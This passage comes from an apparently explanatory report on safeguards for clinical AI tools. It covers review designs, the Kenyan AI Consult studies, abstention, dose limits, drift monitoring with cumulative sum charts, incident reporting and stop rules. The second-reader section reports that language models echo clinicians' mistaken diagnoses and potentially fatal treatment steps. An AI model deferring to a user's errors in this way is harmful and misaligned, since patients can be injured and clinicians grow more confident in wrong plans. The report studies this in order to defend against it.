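In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to use a language model either from the start of each written case or only after answering it themselves. Physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the model's output and 82% afterwards. Those who used the model from the start scored 85%, but the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. They also did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than the physicians who answered first, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance.

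The model alone scored higher on average than either group, so physicians usually gained by following it. The trial is limited evidence against answering first, because that design is meant for cases in which the model is wrong, and the trial did not examine those cases separately.

Answering before seeing the recommendation took about a minute longer per case. The difference rose to a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six of the 43 physicians assigned to answer first, who had not always followed the procedure. Busy ward doctors will probably depart from the procedure more often than physicians in a supervised one-hour session did, for example by typing any number to make the recommendation appear.

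Before reading an AI's draft of a discharge summary, a doctor could note the few facts that the summary must contain, such as which drugs the team stopped and which test results are still to come. This would make omissions easier to spot. Entering a dose first takes only seconds, but writing the whole summary first would defeat the purpose of the draft.

Explanations and training look like weaker alternatives. Explanations did not protect clinicians from biased predictions, and Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which wrong advice cut physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points despite 20 hours of AI literacy training. Patients may also prefer doctors to judge first. In one experiment in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor formed an opinion before seeing the output.

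### Software as the second reader

A hospital can also reverse the roles, so that the clinician writes a plan and the software checks it for mistakes. If the software misses a mistake, the patient gets the treatment the clinician already chose. A wrong comment from the software causes harm only if the clinician changes a sound plan because of it.

The software can't do this job if it simply agrees with the clinician. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Amoei and colleagues describe a later analysis of 58 cases, in which the model repeated all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not.

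Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight language models in 21 configurations on 61 published cases. Each model judged each case first without and then with notes from an invented clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis and proposed harmful next steps. The misleading notes reduced how often the models listed the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%, and newer models may do better still.

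If an AI model repeats a clinician's mistake in a second opinion, the clinician may become more confident in it. Lopez and colleagues reduced this risk by running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. On average, this lowered the share of potentially fatal steps repeated by the models from 32% to 5%. A simpler precaution is to have the software judge the case before it receives the clinician's plan, and only then compare its judgment with the plan.

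### AI Consult in Kenyan primary care

The best real-world evidence on software as a second reader comes from AI Consult, the advice tool in Penda Health's Kenyan primary care clinics, described earlier. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who train for about three years. The first version gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Since January 2025, a second version has checked the notes in the background each time the clinician finishes a section. It shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a serious problem. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can keep their plan.

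*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits during the rollout of the tool's second version, when about half of the clinicians had access to it. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made errors less often than those without it, by the amounts shown in the table.

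| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the differences in diagnosis and treatment errors between clinicians with and without the tool could have been due to chance. Many clinicians were leaving red alerts unresolved, so Penda appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and told clinicians how they ranked on resolving alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the tool, for whom the software ran in the background without showing its alerts. Penda had also made the software faster during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

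Ranking clinicians by how many alerts they resolve is risky because it also rewards them for following wrong alerts. A green result can mislead them too, since the physicians found treatment errors in about a third of visits where the software's last assessment of the treatment was green.

OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The difference between the groups was less clear in patients' reports than in the physicians' ratings. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

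The safety study by Agweyu and colleagues, published in March 2026, covers the earlier version of the software, which gave advice on request. The software gave harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations (115 of 1,469), and clinicians let 58% of that advice into the final records (67 of 115), so 4.6% of all consultations ended with harmful advice in the record. These clinicians had written their own notes before asking for advice, so recording a judgement first is not enough to keep harmful advice out of the record.

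The advice also fully removed an existing risk in 67 consultations and reduced the risk in 51. The researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had flagged as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already chosen. Lopez and colleagues found the same tendency in their experiments, and GPT-4o, the model AI Consult uses, was among the worst.

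The later trial enrolled 9,691 patients and tested the background version. It found no clear difference in treatment failure, and the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians ignored 232 of the alerts and followed 573 only in part. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, so clinicians' failure to make full use of good advice was a larger problem than bad advice. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool added little time.

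Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool wrote better treatment plans, but better plans may do little to change outcomes when treatment fails in only about 2% of patients anyway. The Kenyan results are a good reason to test this design on hospital wards, but they can't show how well it would work there.

### Withholding output that is likely to be wrong

An AI system can be designed to abstain, which means withholding its output when that output is likely to be wrong. In theory, the clinician then decides as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients.

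Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute breathing failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the AI gave an estimate for each condition, and three of those cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked for withholding, nearly always because it was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked ones. The results below cover only decisions about the conditions with marked predictions.

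| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them restored five of those points. Doing so almost eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions that still showed an estimate. For a patient with pneumonia, missing a needed antibiotic can be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

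Clinicians with prior experience of decision support regained all of their lost accuracy, while the others regained a quarter of theirs. The two groups also differed in age and profession, so experience may not explain the difference.

Abstention looked easier in the experiment than it is, because the researchers already knew the correct diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction. Only 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. In the lung pathology trial, withholding the one-third of diagnoses with the lowest estimated probability would have caught all 15 of the AI's errors, but about 93% of the diagnoses withheld from clinicians would have been correct.

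Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals decide in advance how a system should handle uncertain cases, including when it should abstain or refer the case to someone. They describe this as an unproven safeguard that should be tested. The undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues found suggests that showing nothing when a system abstains is a poor default. A dosing tool that withholds its insulin recommendation could instead show the ward's standard dosing chart and require the doctor to enter a dose or a reason for giving none.

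### Dose limits and orders that expire

A hard dose limit blocks any order above a set amount, no matter who or what proposed it. It works even when the reviewer has stopped checking, and it takes no time unless an order exceeds it. But it catches only extreme errors. A limit of 60 units of long-acting insulin would block an order in which a misplaced decimal point turned 18 units into 180, but not an order of 30 units for a woman who needs 18. A limit low enough to block that order would also block orders for many patients who need 30.

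A limit based on the patient's own history can be tighter. A hospital could require a second person to approve any dose more than a quarter above the previous day's dose. Even this rule might not have helped the woman in the insulin case, because 30 units may have been right the day before, when she was still taking the steroid.

Orders that expire automatically limit how long an error can continue. In the fluid case, the order for two litres could have been set to lapse after 500 millilitres unless someone examined the man and renewed it. He would still have received twice the right amount before the check, but only a quarter of what the tool recommended. Expiry doesn't help with a single dose that keeps acting after the patient takes it, such as a slow-release tablet.

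Expiry can also cause harm when nobody is free to renew an order. A few hours without maintenance fluid may not matter, but a gap in antibiotics or in a drug that supports blood pressure could be fatal. Hospitals should let an order lapse only if a gap is safer than continuing, and the software should remind a named person before the order lapses. None of the trials described above included dose limits or expiry, so the case for using them with AI recommendations rests on reasoning like this.

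### Random audit of results the AI handles alone

Some AI results may never reach a human reviewer. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider letting software report normal chest X-rays by itself in the UK, which has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. UK rules prohibit this because a person must sign off each report. The change could save a lot of work, but the amount is uncertain. In studies that set the software to detect more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, it correctly cleared between 28% and 67% of normal ones.

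Once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that the software calls normal, the hospital can no longer find errors by comparing their reports with the software's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of these X-rays, but they have not tested this.

Suppose the software clears 400 X-rays a day and radiologists audit 20 of them. If one cleared X-ray in 200 shows something abnormal, the software misses two patients a day, and the audit finds one about every ten days. The audit helps few of those patients, but it can reveal a sudden fault quickly. If a software update raised the share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal to 5%, and the radiologists recognised every miss they saw, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one on the first day and an 87% chance by the end of the second.

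Amoei and colleagues would rather have reviewers check cases with warning signs, such as a rare illness or an answer that changes when the software runs again. This should find more errors per case reviewed, but it could miss silent failures, which may not come with such signs. In the Philips failure, technicians might have noticed the fault long before two years had passed if they had also reviewed a random sample of recordings with no reported events. Hospitals with enough staff could do both.

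Radiologists would benefit in another way, because they need to see normal X-rays regularly to remain confident about what normal looks like.

### Timed reassessment

Even good review will miss some errors, so staff need to be ready to recognise the harm they cause. In timed reassessment, whenever AI output changes a patient's treatment, staff write down which sign would show harm, when they will check for it and who will check. The table applies this to the three invented cases.

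| Treatment | Sign of harm | When to look | Who looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units of insulin at 22:00 | Low blood sugar or new confusion | 02:00, with a finger-prick test | Night nurse |
| Two litres of fluid from 15:00 | Faster breathing or a need for more oxygen | 15:30, after the first 500 millilitres | Doctor who approved it |
| Slow-release morphine at 10:00 | Slower breathing or unusual drowsiness | 14:00 | Day nurse |

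The nurse in the insulin case would probably have found the low blood sugar four hours earlier if a finger-prick test had been planned for 02:00. In the morphine case, a nurse watching for the drug's effects would have had more reason to act on the 16:00 reading of 11 breaths a minute. Because the plan names the treatment, it also gives staff an early reason to question the recommendation behind it.

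A single well-timed check adds much less work than frequent checks for every patient. Suppose a drug's harmful effect is equally likely to begin at any time between two and four hours after the dose. A check at four hours would find the effect an average of one hour after it began, compared with three hours under six-hourly readings. If AI output changes treatment for ten patients a day on a 30-bed ward, these checks would add ten readings a day, whereas moving every patient from six-hourly to hourly readings would add 600.

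Timed reassessment is inferred from ward practice, not from a trial. Nurses already repeat readings sooner when a patient's score is high. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* offers the closest published advice, recommending that clinicians pause to reconsider the diagnosis when AI output conflicts with what they find at the bedside. Unlike that pause, a timed check does not depend on someone first noticing a problem.

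The method could fail if staff choose the wrong sign to watch. The doctor who approved the fluid didn't know about the man's weak heart and might have planned to watch only his blood pressure, which improved. A standard list of harmful effects for each treatment would reduce that risk. Staff may also start to treat the plan as paperwork, especially if the hospital requires one for every minor change. A sensible starting point would be treatments that can cause serious harm within hours, such as insulin, opioids and large volumes of fluid.

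### When automatic action is safer

A serious objection to adding more human review is that it delays treatment and lets people overrule correct output. Review can also be tiring. Doctors interviewed for *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) found editing AI-drafted notes mentally demanding.

If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who responded as they did in the intensive care simulation would stop about 42 of the unsafe recommendations and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Their review would do more good than harm only if following an unsafe recommendation were, on average, at least six or seven times as harmful as stopping a safe one.

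Insulin probably meets that condition, because an overdose can kill, while a doctor who rejects a safe dose will usually order a similar one. Antibiotics for sepsis may not meet it, because delaying them is dangerous. The simulation may also exaggerate the problem, because its many unsafe recommendations gave the doctors more reason than usual to be suspicious.

Letting a system act on its own is safer than requiring approval first when waiting is dangerous, each change is small and easy to reverse, and a reliable measurement soon shows the effect. These conditions often hold for a ventilator that adjusts oxygen. If a nurse had to approve every change, a patient could be short of oxygen until the nurse arrived.

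A machine that adjusts a patient's oxygen using a finger sensor needs limits that don't depend on that sensor, such as a minimum oxygen setting in case the sensor reads too high. The machine should also alert a nurse when it reaches that minimum or changes the oxygen setting by an unusually large amount within an hour. Staff can check the sensor's readings against a blood sample at set times.

Whether a change needs approval should also depend on its direction. Software could reasonably pause a morphine pump on its own when a patient's breathing slows, because a few minutes of extra pain are usually less dangerous than more morphine. It should not increase the dose without approval. But pausing some drugs is dangerous, since a patient who depends on one to maintain blood pressure could die within minutes without it.

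Long-acting insulin is a poor candidate for automatic dosing because nobody can remove it after the injection, and the harm may not appear for hours. A doctor should approve the dose beforehand, and a nurse should check the patient's blood sugar during the night.

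## How hospitals can detect a failing system across many patients

Careful review and well-timed checks protect individual patients, but they rarely reveal that a system has started to fail, because a doctor who sees a few dozen cases can't tell a fault from bad luck. A hospital that pools every doctor's cases has a much better chance of catching a failure, provided it learns the outcomes soon enough and has decided in advance what would make it switch the software off.

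### How a model gets worse while its code stays the same

Drift is a change in a model's accuracy caused by changes in patients, data or working practices after a hospital starts using it. Babic and colleagues distinguish two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when a hospital opens a cancer ward and its sepsis model starts to score people with unusual blood counts. In concept drift, the same readings come to indicate a different level of risk. If a new drug halves deaths from pneumonia, a model trained on older records will overestimate the risk of death for everyone who receives the drug. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) gives a more routine example, in which a laboratory's new instruments shift its results.

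Drift can ruin a model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, without harming its ranking of patients. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of deteriorating and another 100 a 30% risk. These predictions are accurate at first, but a year later, in two new groups of 100 with the same predictions, 20 low-risk and 60 high-risk patients deteriorate. Actual risk is now double the predicted risk in both groups, yet the ranking score has risen from 0.66 to 0.71. If the hospital calls the rapid response team at a predicted risk of 15%, it won't call the team for the low-risk group, even though their actual risk is 20%.

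### Four hospital systems over two years

*Validation is not enough*, a July 2026 study by Georgy Kopanitsa of the Almazov research centre in St Petersburg, used existing records to follow four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation. The systems predicted deterioration on wards, sepsis, diagnoses in outpatient clinics, and bad outcomes in the 30 days after a scan. They made about 1.8 million predictions in total over 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time, so any loss of accuracy came from the conditions around them.

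The table shows each system's ranking and its calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so the actual gap in risk between high-risk and low-risk patients is smaller than predicted.

| System | Ranking before use | First six months | Later | Slope before use | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
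| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the deterioration and sepsis systems, the ranking barely changed in the first six months, but the slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that watched only the ranking would have missed this change. The study also reports an intercept, which measures whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If the slope and intercept describe a single line, then in the later period a patient with a predicted 2% risk of deteriorating had an actual risk of about 4%, and one with a predicted 80% risk had an actual risk of about 65%. The underestimate at the low end is more worrying because staff may check such a patient less often.

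Kopanitsa concludes that calibration worsened before ranking across the systems. The evidence for this is good for the first two systems but weaker for the others. The scan system's ranking fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while its calibration slope of 0.95 was still statistically compatible with the ideal value of 1. A hospital should monitor both calibration and ranking.

Some warning signs appeared before patients' outcomes were known. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, a growing share of the expected data was missing when the software ran, mostly recent vital signs, pending blood results and unfinished nursing notes. Data also arrived later. These changes came before or alongside the loss of calibration and correlated with it much more closely than changes in patient demographics did.

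A hospital can count missing blood pressures within minutes, but it has to wait much longer to check predictions against outcomes because of label lag. The study puts this lag at 24 to 72 hours for transfers to intensive care, three to 14 days for sepsis, seven to 30 days for outcomes after a scan, and two to eight weeks for outpatient diagnoses.

The same kind of check could have helped in the morphine case, where the dosing tool relied on a kidney test from the man's previous admission. If the hospital had counted how often the tool used test results more than two days old, it might have found the problem before anyone fell ill.

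The study covers one organisation and reports associations. It doesn't test an alarm based on missing data, so it can't show how many false alarms one would produce. Missing data can be harmless, for example when a ward takes in healthier patients and its doctors order fewer tests. Such an alarm would also miss a wrong entry that was complete and on time, like the outdated steroid entry in the insulin case.

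Not every model drifts. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* tracked a blood-culture tool at one hospital for a year from October 2021. The tool's accuracy stayed within statistical limits, even though COVID-19 rules and treatment protocols changed repeatedly during that year.

### Counting patients with a cumulative sum chart

Once outcomes arrive, the hospital has to decide when a rise in bad outcomes is more than chance. If it relies on monthly totals, a fault that starts on the second stays hidden until the end of the month. A cumulative sum chart, a method from industrial quality control, instead updates a running score after every patient.

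Suppose 8% of a hospital's patients normally deteriorate and it wants to detect a rise to 12%. After each patient, the new score is

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + w)

where w is ln(0.12/0.08), or about +0.405, if the patient deteriorated, and ln(0.88/0.92), or about −0.044, if not. Each weight reflects how much likelier that result is at a rate of 12% than at 8%. It takes about nine patients who stay well to cancel out one who deteriorates. The floor at zero prevents a long good spell from building up credit that would hide a later fault. When the score passes a threshold, the hospital investigates.

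At a true rate of 12%, the score rises by about 0.0095 per patient on average. If it starts at zero, it takes an average of about 340 patients to reach a threshold of 4, or about three and a half days at 100 patients a day. Dividing 4 by 0.0095 gives a higher estimate, roughly 420 patients or about four days, because it ignores the floor that keeps the score from falling below zero early on.

A lower threshold finds faults sooner but also produces more false alarms. These are approximate averages for 100 patients a day, before label lag:

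| Alarm threshold | Time to detect a rise to 12% | Time between false alarms if the rate stays at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 days | 3 weeks |
| 4 | 3.4 days | 10 weeks |
| 5 | 4.4 days | 7 months |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 delays detection by a day and cuts false alarms by about two-thirds. This trade-off is even better for a hospital with many systems. Duke Health in North Carolina manages more than 100 algorithms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). With one such chart for each of 100 algorithms, a threshold of 4 would produce more than one false alarm a day, while a threshold of 5 would produce about one every two days. At the lower threshold, the people who investigate the alarms could tire of them, as nurses do of sepsis alerts.

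Label lag, the wait for patients' outcomes to be recorded, adds to the delay. At a threshold of 4, the hospital would learn of a rise in intensive care transfers after four to six days. For sepsis, it would take six to 17 days.

The wait also depends on the size of the fault and of the hospital. The same chart would detect a jump to 20% within about a day, but a rise to 9% would take about three weeks. A small hospital with ten patients a day would need about five weeks to detect the rise to 12%.

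An alarm means only that more patients are deteriorating than before, which could be due to influenza or a shortage of nurses. A second chart, tracking similar patients whom the software doesn't affect, would help to distinguish a software failure from these other causes. If deterioration rises in both groups, the software is probably not the cause.

### When treatment hides a fault or imitates one

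When an alert prompts treatment that keeps a patient from deteriorating, the alert looks false. This can make a model seem less accurate as staff come to trust it and act on more of its alerts. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment, and the treatment works half the time. If staff treat half of the flagged patients, 30 still deteriorate, so 30% of the alerts look correct. A year later, staff treat 90% of them, and only 22 deteriorate. The model is as accurate as before and more patients are staying well, but a hospital that tracks the share of alerts that look correct would conclude that the model is failing.

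One remedy is to monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment, since the alert hasn't changed what happened to them. But doctors tend to leave the lower-risk patients untreated, so these patients are not typical. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a version of the cumulative sum chart to compare, over time, untreated patients who had the same predicted risk.

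They prove that this works under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the only other things that influence both the decision to treat and the outcome are recorded facts that the chart can take into account. The second is that doctors also use unrecorded impressions, but the effect of these stays constant. Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, doctors treat those who look ill, and 20% of the rest deteriorate. The 20% understates the risk for the whole group. But if that rate rises to 28% while doctors choose patients the same way as before, the predictions have become less accurate.

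Doctors may change how they make decisions over time. In one simulation, they began to rely more on their own observations just as the model started to fail, and the chance of detecting the failure fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider it unlikely that the two changes would coincide so exactly.

Heavy trust in the model can also delay detection. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Detection took much longer when the model failed mainly for high-risk patients, because so few of them remained untreated, but trust made little difference when the model failed equally for low-risk and high-risk patients. A hospital whose staff follow alerts closely would therefore have the most trouble detecting failures that mainly affect high-risk patients.

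The method also took months to raise an alarm on real data. Feng and colleagues used past records from San Francisco to simulate monitoring a model that predicts nausea after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019 and the alarm came in late 2020, although, judging from the chart, the change seems to have started in May. Possible causes of the change included new ways of giving anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of patients during the pandemic. The method assumes that outcomes are known immediately, so any wait for outcomes would delay the alarm further.

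Randomly assigning treatment would remove the bias in who gets treated. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers this for a model that predicts readmission, with the hospital randomizing which patients get a follow-up appointment within five days. A hospital could justify that experiment if it didn't know whether the appointments helped, but it couldn't justify withholding antibiotics from patients with suspected sepsis. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical and regulatory limits can rule out untreated comparison groups. A milder option is to withhold the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and let their doctors treat them as they see fit.

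Hospitals can also try to get outcomes sooner. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a method in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the output of an imaging AI. The extracted diagnoses can be wrong, and a radiologist who has seen the AI's output may have repeated its mistake.

The checking model can also change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends running it regularly on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already judged, so that a change in its results shows that the model has changed. Clinicians should also review new cases, because the fixed set may no longer resemble the hospital's patients.

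### What hospitals do in practice

At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, a model predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life preferences with them. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a routine check found the model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the 2022 study of this decline, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt these discussions. Some of the patients affected may have had unnecessary chemotherapy.

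Models can also get worse without a pandemic. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationally, and measured slow change before the pandemic separately from the shock of its first year. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that the share of flagged patients who were truly at risk fell over time.

Parikh believes that many institutions don't routinely monitor their models. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. This figure doesn't measure how many hospitals monitor their tools, since a hospital can monitor a tool whose maker has no plan. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment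 and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies on the governance of hospital AI and also concluded that continuous surveillance is underused.

One reason is the staff time required. At Stanford, an audit of just two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours over eight to ten months. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he didn't believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. That seems too pessimistic, at least about monitoring, since Pennsylvania's routine check found the decline. A hospital with few data specialists could start by counting missing and late inputs, which doesn't require reviewing patients' charts.

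### What incident reports leave out

Charts show only the problems a hospital has chosen to measure. To find other problems, the hospital depends on people to report what looks wrong, and their reports often lack basic facts. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices that the FDA received between 2010 and 2023.

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
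| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Without a date, an investigator can't tell which version of the software was running. The reports also contain little information about software on hospital wards. Nearly two-thirds concern just two products, a home blood glucose meter and a laboratory machine that identifies microbes.

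Of 266 FDA reports on machine-learning devices in an earlier analysis, summarised by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 16% described harm, 9% described effects on the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. Near misses are usually more common than injuries, so most of them probably went unreported. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events, all from 36 devices, about 5% of the devices it examined. The other 95% may have been safe, or people may not have recognised or reported their problems.

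Recalls are a firmer sign that something was wrong, but they come late. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled by August 2024. Half of these recalls came more than 458 days after the device's approval. This interval doesn't measure detection delay, because a fault may begin long after approval, for instance with a software update.

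For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching report in the FDA's database or safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. They may have missed some matches because product names differed. Even so, a hospital that waited for public warnings would have had none for about half of the devices that were later recalled. Devices without a clinical performance study were recalled three times as often as those with one (7.8% against 2.6%), which gives hospitals a reason to monitor them more closely from the start.

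In August 2026 ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports on medical devices since 1972, to errors and near misses involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, Becker's Hospital Review). The service is free and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue a public warning if they identify a wider hazard. ECRI could therefore connect cases that look isolated to each hospital. For example, if two hospitals each report one strange insulin dose, ECRI could see that both use the same software.

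But staff can report an AI error only if they know AI was involved, and many don't. The nurse who gave 30 units of insulin saw a doctor's order, and nothing on it showed that software had proposed the dose. If she had reported the low blood sugar, she would have filed it as a medication error.

MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington area, lets staff mark a safety report as involving AI. Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human factors centre, called this "a weak solution" because staff may blame the problem on something else, according to Healthcare Innovation. Duke Health is introducing a similar mark and has clinicians who understand AI help review the reports. This improves the investigation of marked reports but doesn't help with unmarked ones.

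Some cases are lost at each step between harm and report, and these losses multiply. Suppose a faulty tool harms 20 patients. If staff recognise half of these cases as harm from treatment, suspect the software in a fifth of those and report half of their suspicions, the hospital receives one report.

Hospitals could avoid relying on staff to know whether an AI system was involved. When someone files a report, the reporting system could search the logs for every AI output about that patient in the previous three days and attach each one, with the software version and the data it used. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want reports to include this kind of detail, along with how the user responded and, where possible, how many times people used the system. The TruDi reports lack that last figure.

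### Stop rules

An alarm protects patients only if someone acts on it. A stop rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the hospital restricts a system or switches it off. Without one, staff have to argue about how much evidence is enough to act while the system keeps making recommendations.

Al-Horani and Tadesse propose numerical limits, which they advise each hospital to adjust. A drop of more than 5% in the ranking score or a change of more than 20% in the calibration slope would trigger a review. Changes in the incoming data would have their own limit. Alerts would have three grades: yellow to investigate, orange to recalibrate the model, and red to return to the previous version.

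Based on the averages in Kopanitsa's study, none of the four systems would have crossed the ranking or calibration limit in the first six months. Later, the deterioration system would have crossed the calibration limit, but its ranking performance fell by 4.9%, just within the limit. The outpatient system would never have crossed either limit. Monthly figures might have crossed these limits sooner than the averages, and incoming data might also have crossed its own limit sooner. But a hospital that wants early warning would need tighter limits, which would mean more false alarms.

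Statistical limits are too slow for a fault that can kill within hours. A stop rule for a dosing tool could combine several triggers, as in this invented example:

| Trigger | Immediate action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Two severe cases of low blood sugar within 24 hours, both after doses the tool recommended | Switch off insulin recommendations throughout the hospital | Senior nurse or doctor in charge that night |
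| More than 5% of recommendations rely on a kidney test over two days old | Switch off recommendations for drugs that the kidneys clear | Pharmacist on call |
| The cumulative sum chart passes its threshold | Have a second person check every dose during the investigation | Quality team, the next morning |

At night, someone in the building should know how to switch off a tool and have the authority to do so without permission from the supplier or a committee. They also need to know that nobody will blame them if the alarm proves false, or they may wait until morning. Switching the tool back on can take longer and should require a pharmacist and a technical specialist to agree that they have found and fixed the fault.

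Making a system easy to switch off is sensible when staff have a safe substitute, as they do for insulin. It is riskier for a sepsis alert. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, switching the alerts off needlessly would delay recognition of sepsis in nine of the 50 septic patients if staff had been using the alerts well. If a sepsis model starts to miss patients, the night manager could leave its alerts on and have nurses check unflagged patients more often.

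The hospital also has to decide beforehand what will replace the tool. The ward's standard dosing chart could replace an insulin tool, and NEWS2 with more frequent readings could replace a deterioration model. Both take staff time, so a ward that has cut posts because of the software may not manage without it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin advise hospitals to define such procedures in advance. Hospitals should also practise them, because nurses and doctors who joined after the tool arrived may never have worked without it.

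Returning to an earlier version of the software helps only if an update caused the fault. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, an alert failed when the code for amiodarone changed, and its earlier versions would have failed too.

The hospital then has to find the patients the fault has already affected. Because the fault began before the alarm, the search has to start from an earlier date. On a cumulative sum chart, the last time the score was zero gives a rough estimate of when the rate rose, and the search should begin some days before that. For the dosing tool that makes 200 recommendations a day, if the fault started ten days ago, staff would have 2,000 recommendations to check.

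A technician can use the logs to rerun the tool with corrected data for everyone at once and list the patients whose dose would have been different. Patients with an active order come first, because a nurse may be about to give the next dose. When the fault is a missing alert, there may be no wrong output to search for, so the team has to run the corrected model on the records of everyone who was on the wards at the time.

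One named person should be responsible for the list and record when a clinician has reviewed each patient. In the Philips case, individual clinicians had to do the search themselves. Some affected patients will have gone home, perhaps with the wrong dose on their discharge papers, and someone has to call them and correct the copy sent to their family doctor.
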